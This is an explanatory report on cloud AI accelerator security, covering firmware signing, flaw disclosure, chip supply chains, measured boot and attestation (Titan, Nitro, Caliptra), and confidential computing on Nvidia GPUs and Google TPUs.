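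AWS sometimes announces flaws that only it could fix. According to stack.watch, a site that tracks CVE entries, AWS repaired a flaw on October 7, 2026 that could have let users of Athena, its database query service, read the text of other customers' queries, and disclosed it on October 22. The site counted 209 AWS flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 46 in all of 2025. None of those it listed between October 15 and November 16 was in Neuron.

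### What changes when vendor and operator are one company

Changing the firmware on an Nvidia GPU rented from AWS takes two companies, because Nvidia holds the signing key and AWS controls the machine. AWS can't run altered firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, and Nvidia needs AWS or a customer to install anything on AWS's servers. An intruder, a dishonest employee or a government with a secret order would have to get past both companies. With a rented Trainium chip, AWS holds the signing key and also controls the machine.

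Separate companies also have reason to look for each other's mistakes. Google worked with Intel on a review of TDX, the feature that is supposed to keep a cloud operator out of a customer's virtual machine. The review identified dozens of vulnerabilities, bugs and possible improvements, including one flaw that allowed full compromise (SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*). Venables's *Google researchers discover 'Reptar,' a new CPU vulnerability* describes three serious flaws that Google's researchers had found earlier, in 2023, in Intel and AMD processors. Because Intel and AMD also sell to other clouds, those clouds' customers benefited from Google's work.

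Google found the problems only after the flawed processors were in use, and few cloud companies have researchers who can do this kind of work. These examples show that an operator can examine a vendor's chip closely, but they all involve general-purpose processors, so they are not evidence that anyone has examined Nvidia's GPU firmware as closely.

The main argument for making a single company responsible is speed. AWS owns every Trainium chip in use, so it can send them all a firmware fix without waiting for another firm's release. Fewer people know about the flaw before it is fixed, and there is less time for it to leak. AWS finished repairing the Athena flaw 15 days before it told anyone, whereas the two Nvidia driver flaws were public for 13 and 59 days before Amazon had packages ready. Athena is not a chip, but AWS has the same control over Trainium's firmware. AWS also has its own business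 to protect, because much of Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models, runs on Trainium, according to Infobae.

Amazon also has some internal separation. Since December 2025 its chip group, Annapurna, has been outside AWS, with its own profit-and-loss account. It belongs to an organisation whose head, Peter DeSantis, reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). AWS is now in effect a customer of Annapurna and could refuse bad firmware. But both answer to Jassy, and AWS's own customers have no way to know whether it has ever refused a release.

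Whether fast patching or an independent signer matters more depends on whom the customer fears. One company that can patch its whole fleet quickly is probably safer against outside attackers who exploit ordinary bugs than two companies that have to coordinate. But fast patching doesn't help against the operator itself, or someone who can compel it, and there the loss of an independent signer is serious. A hospital that mainly worries about criminals could reasonably choose the rented custom chip. An AI company that worries about Amazon or Google copying its model has a harder decision, especially since both develop their own models.

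### A custom chip in someone else's building

The two roles separate again when the designer places its chips in another firm's data centre, which Amazon and Google are both moving towards. The firms listed for firmware in the table below are inferences from who designs the chips.

| | TPUs at Oracle | TPU 8tx at selected customers | Trainium in a buyer's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2027 | "Coming soon" | Late 2027 |
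| Runs the building | Oracle | Customer | Buyer |
| Writes and signs firmware | Google | Google; AMD for the host processor | Amazon |
| Installs firmware fixes | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Announces flaws | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Has the hardware at hand to inspect | Oracle | Customer | Buyer |

Oracle says it will supply the power, cooling and data-centre networking for the TPUs. Its announcement does not mention firmware or which company's staff will administer the machines. If Google manages them remotely, Oracle's role is closer to a landlord's, and the separation is weaker than it appears. For this purpose, the operator is whoever controls the management controller, the small computer that can change the other layers' start-up code, and a contract should name that company.

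There may be a fourth party. Nellis reports that Oracle's customers increasingly pay for the chips themselves, so one company could own a chip that Oracle houses and Google keeps updated. Google is also working with the investment firm Blackstone on a separate American cloud that will offer TPUs, according to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026).

The confidential TPU 8tx relies on an independent company, AMD, for part of its security. Its AMD host processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor, but no outside company has announced a comparable review of the TPU's own firmware. TechRadar also notes that key security details of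 the system remain unpublished. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the design lowers the risk of a building's operator reaching sensitive data. That protects the model's owner from the host company, but it does much less to protect either of them from Google.

Amazon plans to start by selling ready-to-use Trainium systems. Its engineers are already testing the chips in data centres that AWS did not build and with other makers' networking equipment, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon has not yet published a way to order the systems.

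With Outposts, AWS already puts its own Nitro servers in customers' buildings and provides its services from them. If Trainium follows that model, Amazon will still run the machines, and the customer will own little more than the room. If Amazon instead sells Trainium as Nvidia sells GPUs, the buyer will install firmware itself and need public notices of flaws. The buyer could also examine the hardware, as the owner of a GPU can, unless the contract forbids it.

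### An AI developer that writes its own low-level code

Large AI companies often skip the provider's compiler for the most important operations and write *kernels*, small programs that specify exactly how the chip carries out one operation. (These are unrelated to operating system kernels.) On Trainium they do this through the Neuron Kernel Interface. Amazon's Ron Diamant told Bloomberg that Anthropic and OpenAI would spend a lot of effort on "the last 5% of performance".

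In 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers to get Amazon's Trainium chips running, with help from Amazon's staff, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 both to answer users' requests and to generate material for training.

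Anthropic's table is the one for a rented Trainium chip with a row added for its kernels.

| Layer | Writes | Signs | Installs fixes | Announces flaws | Outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's kernels | Anthropic | No one has to | Anthropic | Anthropic, if it chooses to | Only what Anthropic shares |

AWS also supplies ready-made kernels, 22 of them new in its May 2026 release, so a developer's software may mix these with its own. Amazon decides which of the chip's functions outsiders can use, and in that release it made another Trainium3 instruction available to kernel writers (AWS, 2026). Writing kernels gives Anthropic no say over the firmware or the signing key.

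Anthropic's close control of Amazon's chips restores part of the missing outside check. Its engineers learn how long each step should take and notice when something changes, so they are among the few people outside Amazon who could spot odd behaviour in its firmware. But they would probably miss a change that didn't affect speed or results. Anthropic also depends heavily on Amazon's chips, so it might well report a problem privately and leave the announcement to Amazon.

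Customers with fewer engineers get much less insight. An executive at an AWS partner called the earlier Trainium software a black box and said developers were confused about why the chips behaved as they did (Heute's *Amazon greift Nvidia mit eigenen KI-Chips an*, citing other press reports). The open-source TorchNeuron should help, and AWS accepts proposed changes to it, but it sits well above the firmware.

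### Following one firmware flaw

Suppose a researcher rents an accelerator and finds that its firmware does not always clear the memory between customers, so a carefully written program can read fragments of the previous customer's data. The flaw is hypothetical, but the steps below follow the companies' usual practice where they have published it.

If the chip is an Nvidia GPU, the researcher reports the flaw to Nvidia, which writes and signs the fix. Many cloud companies and private owners have to install it, so Nvidia can't keep the flaw secret for long. AWS tests the new firmware and restarts its servers. Customers can read Nvidia's notice, ask AWS whether it has installed the fix, and compare its answer with another cloud's. AWS would have trouble calling the flaw minor if Nvidia had rated it serious. Attackers can also read the notice while some servers are still running the old firmware.

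Flaws found on a rented Trainium chip are reported to AWS. In its Neuron documentation, AWS asks people to contact its security team rather than post flaws publicly (*Security Disclosures*). AWS coordinates any public notice with the person who reported the flaw and prefers that both publish at the same time. Amazon's engineers could write a fix and install it across the fleet within days, but customers would learn of it only if AWS or the researcher published. If Amazon's own staff had found the flaw, no outsider would be able to press for an announcement. A customer whose data had been in the affected memory would also have to rely on AWS to find out whether anyone had read it.

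When a TPU in Oracle's data center has a flaw, Google writes the fix, but Oracle may have to agree on when the machines restart. Oracle and its customers might want to wait, because a restart could interrupt a training run across thousands of chips. Google might want to restart sooner because its name is on the chip. The delay also lets Oracle, which knows about the flaw, warn its customers even if Google would prefer not to tell them.

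On a TPU 8tx, the AMD host might enforce the fix by refusing to admit a TPU with outdated firmware, but Google has not said whether the host's check covers firmware versions. Customers of Google's confidential virtual machines can already check AMD's firmware in a similar way. After a serious flaw in AMD's processors, Google Cloud published the minimum firmware versions that contained the fix, and customers could look for them in the attestation report, the signed statement of what the hardware has loaded.

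Anthropic might find the flaw before any researcher, since its kernels manage memory directly and its engineers could notice values they had not put there. Amazon would have good reason to tell Anthropic early in any case, because clearing memory takes time and a fix could slow programs that Anthropic has tuned for the last few percent of speed. Anthropic would then know weeks before a small Trainium customer did. Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, were in the memory, but users who buy from Anthropic have no contract with AWS and will hear about the flaw only if Anthropic tells them. A business that sends private data to a model on a rented custom chip should therefore ask the model's developer to pass on any security notice it receives from the chip's owner.

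## Checking that the chip and its firmware are genuine

Knowing which company signs an accelerator's firmware helps a customer only if the installed chip is the one its designer ordered and runs the firmware that company signed. Start-up checks can catch altered firmware, but they run on the chip itself, so they rely on its circuits being genuine. Many companies handle those circuits before the chip reaches a data centre.

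### From the design to the rack

A chip begins as source code, written in a hardware language, that describes what its circuits should do. Software turns that code into a list of logic gates, and other software arranges the gates and wires into a layout. The cloud provider usually designs the parts that make its chip distinctive, such as the arithmetic units. A partner such as Broadcom or Marvell does much of the layout and often supplies the circuits for links and memory. Specialist firms supply other blocks under licence. The chips on Amazon's Nitro cards, for example, contain Arm processor cores, according to AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026).

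TSMC makes the masks, which work like stencils for printing the layout onto silicon, and manufactures the chips. Memory makers supply the HBM stacks, and a packaging line joins them to the chips. Broadcom's newest platform combines four computing dies (separate pieces of silicon), a fifth die for input and output, and six HBM modules in one package, according to Tom's Hardware. Board makers then mount the packages on circuit boards, and carriers deliver the finished systems.

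| Step | Who handles the chip | Possible hidden change | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Cloud provider, design partner, licensors | Extra logic that a rare input switches on | Code review, simulation, mathematical proof |
| Gates and layout | Design partner, makers of design software | Logic added after the review | Proof that the layout still matches the code |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Altered masks | Photographing the layers of sample chips |
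| Packaging | Packaging line, memory makers | A substituted or additional die | X-rays, electrical tests |
| Key setting | Test company | Copied or forged device keys | Chips that generate their own secrets, a registry of genuine chips |
| Boards and delivery | Board maker, carriers | Replaced firmware, an extra device on the board | Inspection, start-up checks |

Ordinary factory tests check for broken circuits and are poor at finding extra ones. Testers send patterns of bits through the chip and compare the results with the right answers. A chip with a hidden circuit triggered only by one particular 64-bit number would pass unless the test included that number. At a billion random numbers a second, testers would take about 585 years on average to reach it.

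Designers can do better with *equivalence checking*, in which software proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. This catches gates added after engineers reviewed the source code. It can't catch anything that was in the source code from the start, because both descriptions then contain it.

The most direct test of a finished chip is to grind it away one layer at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. How well this works depends on what share of the chips the attacker changed. Altered masks affect every chip they print, so one sample might be enough. But if someone swapped one chip in a thousand on the way to the data centre, a lab that destroyed 50 chips would have about a 5% chance of finding a bad one.

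Labs can also compare a chip's power use and timing with those of a trusted chip, without damaging either. But normal variation between chips can mask the effect of a small added circuit, especially in a chip as large as Microsoft's Maia 200, which has more than 140 billion transistors. Tenants can't run any of the physical tests because they have neither the chip nor its layout.

Firmware is easier to attack than circuits. Changing a circuit requires access to the design or the factory, and the attacker cannot correct a mistake afterwards, while changing firmware requires a file and a way to install it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists three ways this could happen: a compromised manufacturer could install malicious firmware, someone could install it after intercepting the hardware in transit, or an insider could load it as an update.

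### Stolen chip secrets

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card Google designed for these machines.

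In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

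None of the charges involved tampering with a chip. The Justice Department's list of stolen secrets does not include signing keys, and without one a thief could not produce firmware that would pass a TPU's signature check. The stolen documents could still help someone look for flaws. Google says it follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. If the TPU meets that standard, which outsiders cannot check, the theft harmed Google commercially but did little damage to the chip's security.

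The case also shows how long an insider can go undetected. Ding copied files for almost a year, and NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports that he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office. Changing a design is harder than reading documents because colleagues normally have to approve the change, but a company that took almost a year to notice the copying can't be sure it would quickly notice a subtle change to a design.

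### A circuit that AI agents designed

Amazon's AI agents spent a week running experiments on a key training circuit for Trainium4. Ron Diamant attributed part of the rise in the chip's performance target to the result, according to MarketBeat (2026). The agents ran on Trainium chips and used design tools running on Graviton processors, and the same work would have taken engineers months (UDN's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目* (2026)).

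The fullest description of the checking is a single sentence in MarketBeat's automated summary of Diamant's talk. Other tools checked correctness, performance and power consumption while the agents worked. Separate tools are a sensible safeguard because the agents don't check their own work. How much the checks prove depends on how the tools tested correctness, which the summary does not explain.

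Arithmetic circuits are good candidates for this kind of automation. A multiplier has an exact specification, so an equivalence checker can prove that it returns the right product for every possible input, whoever or whatever designed it. Simulation checks only the inputs someone tries. Neither method shows whether the circuit's power use reveals the numbers passing through it. Circuits that control access to memory are harder to check because someone first has to write down every case in which access should fail.

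Diamant told The Korea Times that Amazon is aiming for agents that "can run for a week with minimal human intervention". Engineers would then look at fewer of the intermediate designs, and Amazon would depend more on the checking tools to find mistakes.

### How a chip starts up

Once a chip is in a server, the operator needs evidence of which chip it is and what code it has loaded. Google's Titan, a separate security chip on the server's boards, is designed to provide this evidence, and Google has published much of its start-up process. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into their own chips, serves the same purpose.

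Checking that a chip is genuine starts at the factory, where each device gets its own key. Titan chips get theirs in a locked room at an assembly and test company, with no people present, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. A machine places the new chip on contacts that connect it to another Titan chip, the Scribe. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its *fuses*, tiny links that change permanently when burned. It derives a pair of keys from the secret and gives the Scribe only the public one. The Scribe signs a record of that key, which goes into Google's registry. When a server later joins Google's network, Google looks up its Titan chip in the registry, where a counterfeit would have no entry.

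Because the chip creates its own secret, the factory never holds a list of secrets that could leak. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so stealing the Scribe would not give a thief the key. Caliptra also stores a secret in fuses, and the chip's owner can add another after delivery, so a copy of the factory secret is not enough to impersonate the chip. But the CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, leaves factory security to the chip maker.

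When the server powers on, Titan holds the main processor in reset so that it can't run anything. Titan then runs its own first code from read-only memory built into the chip. Nobody can change this code after manufacture, which protects it from intruders but also prevents the maker from fixing mistakes. For this reason, AWS applied formal methods, or mathematical proofs about software, to the equivalent code in its Nitro Controller (AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*).

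The first code that Titan runs checks the signature on Titan's firmware, and the firmware then checks the signature on the main processor's start-up code. Titan lets the processor start only if that second check succeeds. Google keeps the private key for signing Titan's firmware in an offline device, and several people must approve the key's use.

The chip also needs a trustworthy copy of the matching public key, or an intruder could supply a new key along with the new firmware. To prevent this, Caliptra stores a 384-bit fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys in fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes data-centre hardware standards, also requires a way to revoke firmware that the maker has already signed.

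*Rollback protection* enforces that last requirement. Suppose version 7 of Titan's firmware has a serious flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall it and use the flaw. Titan guards against this by tying its keys to version numbers. Version 7 can obtain the keys for versions up to 7 but not the key for version 8. After releasing the fix, Google encrypts each server's new network credentials with the version 8 key. A server that goes back to version 7 can't decrypt them, so it gets no work and no customer data (Google Cloud).

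Caliptra records the lowest acceptable firmware version in fuses, so that minimum can only go up. Another fuse turns the version check off, so a customer who relies on a report from a chip with Caliptra should find out whether the maker has used that fuse.

### A measured-boot example

Measured boot keeps its record of fingerprints in a *register*, a small piece of storage that software can add to but not overwrite. For each component, the chip calculates

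new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means writing two values one after the other. The old register value goes into every calculation, so the final value depends on all the components and their order.

A toy hash function, H, makes this easy to follow by hand. It squares a number, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder as two digits. The three components are a boot loader (12), the firmware (25) and a control program (33), and the register starts at 00. An intruder changes the firmware from 25 to 26.

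| Component | H(component), approved | Joined with old value | New value | H(component), altered | Joined with old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 47 | 0047 | 75 | 47 | 0047 | 75 |
| Firmware | 43 | 7543 | 44 | 94 | 7594 | 08 |
| Control program | 22 | 4422 | **48** | 22 | 0822 | **79** |

For the boot loader, 12² is 144, which leaves a remainder of 47 when divided by 97. Joining 00 and 47 gives 0047, and 47² is 2,209, which leaves a remainder of 75. The two runs differ from the firmware onwards. The control program is identical in both, but the final value is 79 instead of 48, so a customer who knows the expected value will see that something has changed.

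An intruder could try to conceal the altered firmware by making it misreport the fingerprint of the next component. If it reported the control program's fingerprint as 16 instead of 22, the register would hold 0816, which gives 48 again. Finding that number takes at most 100 guesses in the toy version, but would take about 10⁷⁷ with a real 256-bit hash function, which is infeasible.

The intruder would gain much more by changing the code that measures the boot loader. The altered code could put 47, 43 and 22 into the register and then load anything. The first code therefore has to be immutable, and a hidden change to the circuits beneath it would be very damaging.

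The chip must then sign the register's value so that nobody can forge the report. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, which documents an open-source chip based on Google's experience with Titan, describes how to also bind the signing keys to the code. At each stage, the chip mixes the next component's fingerprint into the secret it derives its keys from. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key, and its certificate contains the altered fingerprint.

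The record also has to include the chip's settings. Engineers use debug ports to read a chip's internal registers when something goes wrong, and an operator could leave one open on a chip running the approved firmware. Caliptra measures whether debug features are on, and Google says it admits a server to production only if the settings match what it intended.

### Titan, Nitro and Caliptra compared

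These systems clearly protect the host, but it is harder to tell from public documents whether they also cover the accelerator's firmware, which matters most to someone renting a custom chip.

Titan sits between a processor and the storage that holds its start-up code, so it can read every byte before the processor does. An early Google paper, *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, describes using Titan with an Intel chipset, a management controller and a network card. Google Cloud adds that Titan might be paired with a machine learning accelerator. This shows that the design can protect a TPU's firmware, but not that every TPU generation uses a Titan chip to do so.

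Google itself sets the reference values for Titan. It writes a signed policy for each server that lists the expected hardware and fingerprints, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*. Before giving the server any work, Google's scheduler sends a random number and compares the signed answers with the policy. Most failures come from bugs in software updates, and Google automatically stops an update when failures rise.

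Google runs this check for its own benefit, and customers do not see the policy. Fenner and Andersen, two Google engineers, explain that Titan works through proprietary interfaces that only Google's infrastructure can use. Customers learn that Google checks its servers but get no report they can verify themselves.

Google has been more open for at least one customer. In June 2026 it announced that Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for private AI requests, would run partly on Google Cloud. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Titan is the root of trust there, and the two companies built an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect. However, that system uses Nvidia GPUs, so it does not let outsiders inspect the TPU's firmware.

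AWS divides the job between the Nitro Controller and the Nitro Security Chip. The Nitro Controller, the main Nitro card, checks its own start-up code and manages the firmware of the server's other components. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, keeps the processors and the management controller in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified the firmware. It also stops the main processors from rewriting firmware. Without this protection, a customer who rents a whole physical machine could leave malicious firmware behind for the next customer.

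AWS says the Controller verifies the BIOS, the management controller's code and "all other system firmware". That could include Trainium's firmware, but the document mentions Trainium only as another product of the team that designs Nitro. Outside certification does not settle the question either, because AWS's 2026 security policy for a US government cryptography standard covers only the encryption and hashing engine on the Nitro cards, at the lowest of the standard's four levels.

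AWS customers can set some reference values themselves. In AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer builds a machine image, records its fingerprints and tells AWS's key service to release a key only to a machine whose fingerprints match. An image for Trainium would normally contain the Neuron driver and runtime, so the fingerprints could cover those and any firmware files that come with them. They would not cover firmware that AWS installs on the chip itself. AWS holds the reference values for that firmware.

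Caliptra is the closest of the three designs to the accelerator because it sits inside the chip. This also protects it from someone with access to the board tampering with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the processor. Google Cloud says Caliptra supports trust in the firmware on its "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", which is the clearest public statement that any of these systems covers a custom accelerator's own firmware. Google Cloud does not say which TPU generations include Caliptra.

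Caliptra's protection depends on its version. Caliptra 1.0 came out in February 2024 and 2.0 in April 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Google also announced Ironwood in April 2025, so if Ironwood has Caliptra, it is probably a version before 2.0. In the earlier design, the rest of the chip measures its own firmware and passes the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If the measuring code is malicious, Caliptra can sign a false record, a threat listed in the specification. From 2.0, chip makers can choose a mode in which Caliptra also handles secure boot for the whole chip.

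Anyone can read Caliptra's code, and the security firm NCC Group (2023) tested whether attackers could get around its firmware checks. The rest of the chip is not open in this way. Outsiders can in principle work out the reference value for Caliptra's own firmware, but only Google can publish the value for its TPU firmware. Caliptra also leaves out much of the supply chain. It does not cover how the foundry integrates the block into the chip or how the maker tests the finished product, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). Its threat model also excludes attackers who open the package.

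| | Titan | Nitro Controller and Security Chip | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate chip on the board | Card in the server and chip on the main board | Inside the processor or accelerator |
| Covers the host's firmware | Yes | Yes | If the host's processor includes it |
| Covers the accelerator's firmware | Possibly; Google says it can be paired with one | Unclear | Yes on some TPUs, according to Google, which names no generations |
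| Who supplies the reference values | Google, for its own checks | AWS; the customer, for its own machine image | The chip's maker, except for Caliptra's open code |

A customer who wants to rely on any of these systems should ask the provider for both a signed report that covers the accelerator's firmware and a published reference value to compare it with.

### What a valid signature leaves open

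A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this code, but not that the code is free of flaws. Makers sign code before they know about its flaws, which is why rollback protection exists. Some Neuron drivers that AWS released through its normal channels later needed security fixes, and a check of their origin would have found nothing wrong.

An intruder might also tamper with the firmware before the maker signs it. If someone alters the build system that turns source code into firmware, the malicious firmware gets a genuine signature and its fingerprint becomes the reference value. Google acknowledges the problem and says it has invested heavily in protecting its build system. Outsiders could catch such a change by building the firmware themselves, but they would need the source code and a repeatable build.

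A signature also does not show that the code does only what its maker says, since a maker can sign harmful firmware. Protections that stop an operator from accessing data while a chip processes it have the same weakness if they depend on that firmware.

Caliptra is a partial remedy because it can require both the manufacturer and the device's owner to approve its firmware (CHIPS Alliance). For a GPU that a cloud provider buys from a chipmaker, the manufacturer and owner would be different companies. For a TPU rented from Google, Google is both, so the second approval adds a step inside one company. The second approval could be a stronger check on TPUs in Oracle's data centres if Oracle held the owner's key and could refuse an update, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

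Publishing the reference values would help even where one company holds every key. If all customers could see the same list of approved fingerprints, a special firmware version that the provider loaded for one of them would produce a fingerprint missing from the list. Outsiders could also ask why a new entry had appeared, even if they could not read the code behind it.

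## Keeping the operator and other customers away from the data

A genuine chip running approved firmware can still expose private data if the wrong person can reach its memory. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a model on a rented accelerator. Five kinds of reader might want them:

- another tenant, whose program runs on the same server or gets the same chip an hour later
- a rogue administrator, who works for the cloud provider and misuses a work login
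- someone with physical access, such as a technician who clips a probe to a cable
- the provider as a whole, if its management decides to read the data
- a state that compels the provider, by court order or secret demand

Those who might read a customer's data differ mainly in what they can change. Another tenant can only run programs, and a technician can only tamper with the machines within reach. An administrator can use whatever tools the provider has already built. The provider can build new tools and sign firmware that contains them, and a state can order the provider to do so.

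Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and networks, but not while a processor is working on it. *Confidential computing* protects data during processing, using trusted execution environments and attestation. An accelerator makes this harder because it is a second device with its own memory and firmware, and someone could tap its link to the host.

### Nvidia's confidential GPUs

Nvidia's system is a useful comparison because Nvidia makes the chip but does not run the data center. Google already rents out GPUs that use this system. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google pairs the H100 with Intel processors and the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD processors, and the customer turns on the GPU's confidential mode after creating the virtual machine.

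On the host, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software can't read. This prevents a GPU from copying data directly out of the host's memory as it normally does, so in confidential mode the driver and the GPU first set up a shared secret key. The driver encrypts each batch of data and puts it in a shared part of memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. An operator who reads the shared memory or taps the link to the GPU gets only encrypted data.

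Encrypting the link does not protect the data if the device at the other end is fake, so each GPU signs its attestation report with its own private key. Nvidia certifies the matching public key and publishes the reference values for checking the report.

The last step is key release. The hospital encrypts its records before uploading them and leaves the key with a key service, which releases it only after checking one report from the processor and another from the GPU.

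The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It relies on circuits that block requests from the host, and on the memory being inside the chip's package, where it is difficult to attach a probe.

To read the hospital's records, Google would have to defeat Intel's or Nvidia's protection or get one of those companies to help. Researchers have published attacks on this kind of protection (covered in a later section), but these attacks take far more effort than logging in.

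Google Cloud's confidential GPU machines suit only fairly small models. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out clusters of these machines, and the only H100 machine type it lists has one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The open model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so it would need at least nine of these GPUs working together. Nvidia's larger Blackwell systems can also encrypt the links between GPUs, but Google's list does not include them.

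### From a phone to a TPU

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for phone features that need a bigger model than the phone can run. It runs Gemini models on TPUs. Google promises in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that the data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google".

Suppose a phone asks for a summary of a recorded conversation.

1. The phone proves to a separate server that it is a real device and gets an anonymous token, which lets it use the service without identifying its owner.
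2. It sends its traffic through a relay that another company runs, so the service does not learn the phone's internet address.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to a frontend program, which runs in a trusted execution environment on an AMD processor, and checks that program's identity.
4. The frontend passes the request to other programs on protected AMD processors. Google's own protocol, ALTS, encrypts these connections, and each side checks the other's credentials before a connection opens.
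5. A server with TPUs receives the request and Gemini writes the summary.
6. The summary goes back to the phone, and the system discards the data when the session ends.

The phone directly checks only the first server. It relies on that server to have checked the next one, and so on down to the TPU. Google calls this transitive trust.

Google gives a server its credentials based on the start-up checks that the server's Titan chip reports. Borg Prime, the central controller of the system that assigns work to Google's servers, compares each report with Google's policy for that machine. Google also uses Keystore, its internal key store, to authenticate the servers to each other. Servers that pass these checks get a secret key, and phones won't connect to a server that can't prove it holds that key.

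Borg Prime and Keystore are therefore part of the trusted computing base, although they don't process users' requests. Someone who could add a false entry to the policy, or copy the secret key, might, without access to a TPU, set up a server that phones would accept.

The AMD processors in this chain provide a trusted execution environment (TEE). For the TPUs, Google uses what it calls a hardened platform, with privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE". Google began adding the necessary features with Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Administrators can't open a command line on these servers, even in an emergency, and only approved programs run there. By default, no data leaves the system, not even in error logs.

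Google's hardened TPU platform is a strong defence against a rogue administrator, but only if Google built it as described. Google wrote the software that protects the data on this platform, whereas with a GPU in confidential mode, the operator's software is outside the protected area. Google does not explain which protections the TPU's circuits enforce and which depend on software.

The relay and the tokens limit the damage if one of these protections fails. Suppose an intruder controls one server out of 10,000 and the system spreads requests evenly. Someone who makes ten requests a day would have about a 0.1% chance each day of sending one to that server (1 − 0.9999¹⁰). The intruder could read whatever arrived there but could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. The text of a request might still reveal who sent it.

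Outsiders can check part of this. Google publishes the fingerprints of the service's application programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic, and owners of its Pixel phones can see in their network logs when the phone used the service. The security firm NCC Group has also audited the design. But in November 2025 the servers' attestation was still "internal-facing", and Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence in later releases. Outsiders could see the list of approved programs but could not confirm that the TPU server at the end of the chain was running one of them.

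### TPU 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU system with confidential computing for cloud customers. Google Cloud intends it for governments and regulated companies that run models and agents alongside their most sensitive data. According to TechRadar, the accelerator uses the same silicon as the 8t, Google's training chip. The main security change is the AMD host.

AMD's processor encrypts the customer's virtual machine, as it does in Google's other confidential services. Once it has checked a TPU, it lets the TPU read the protected memory directly. The H100 has to move its data through a shared staging area, which adds encryption and copying in each direction. Direct access avoids these extra steps, which may be why Google claims almost no loss of speed.

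According to AMD, prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit between the host and the accelerators. While the TPU processes them, they are protected only by "hardware isolation", meaning that circuits keep others out but the data is unencrypted. The H100 has the same limitation. AMD also notes that the cloud provider has to enable AMD's security features, so a customer should check the attestation report to confirm that they are on.

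AMD calls the 8tx "the first cloud Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) system with hardware-enforced confidential computing". The claim is fair if it refers to TPUs that customers can rent. Private AI Compute had already been protecting data on TPUs for a year, but Google runs that service for phone users, and nobody can put their own model on it. According to Google's cloud documentation in August 2026, customers still could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. "Hardware-enforced" may mark a second difference, because Google had only called the earlier TPU platform comparable to a trusted execution environment. Neither company has explained the distinction.

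The 8tx has not shipped, and in November Google had given no specifications, prices or dates for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. TechRadar cites a report that links the choice of host to Google's qualification schedule for 2027. Until the 8tx ships, a customer who wants to rent an accelerator with an independent company's attestation has to use a GPU.

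### Amazon's ban on operator access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its servers to give its staff no way to reach customers' data. Most cloud servers run a large *hypervisor*, the program that divides one machine among several customers, along with the provider's own tools for storage, networking and monitoring. AWS moved the storage, networking and monitoring work onto its Nitro cards and kept a small hypervisor with no command line or remote login. Administrators can use only a fixed set of commands, and the system logs each one.

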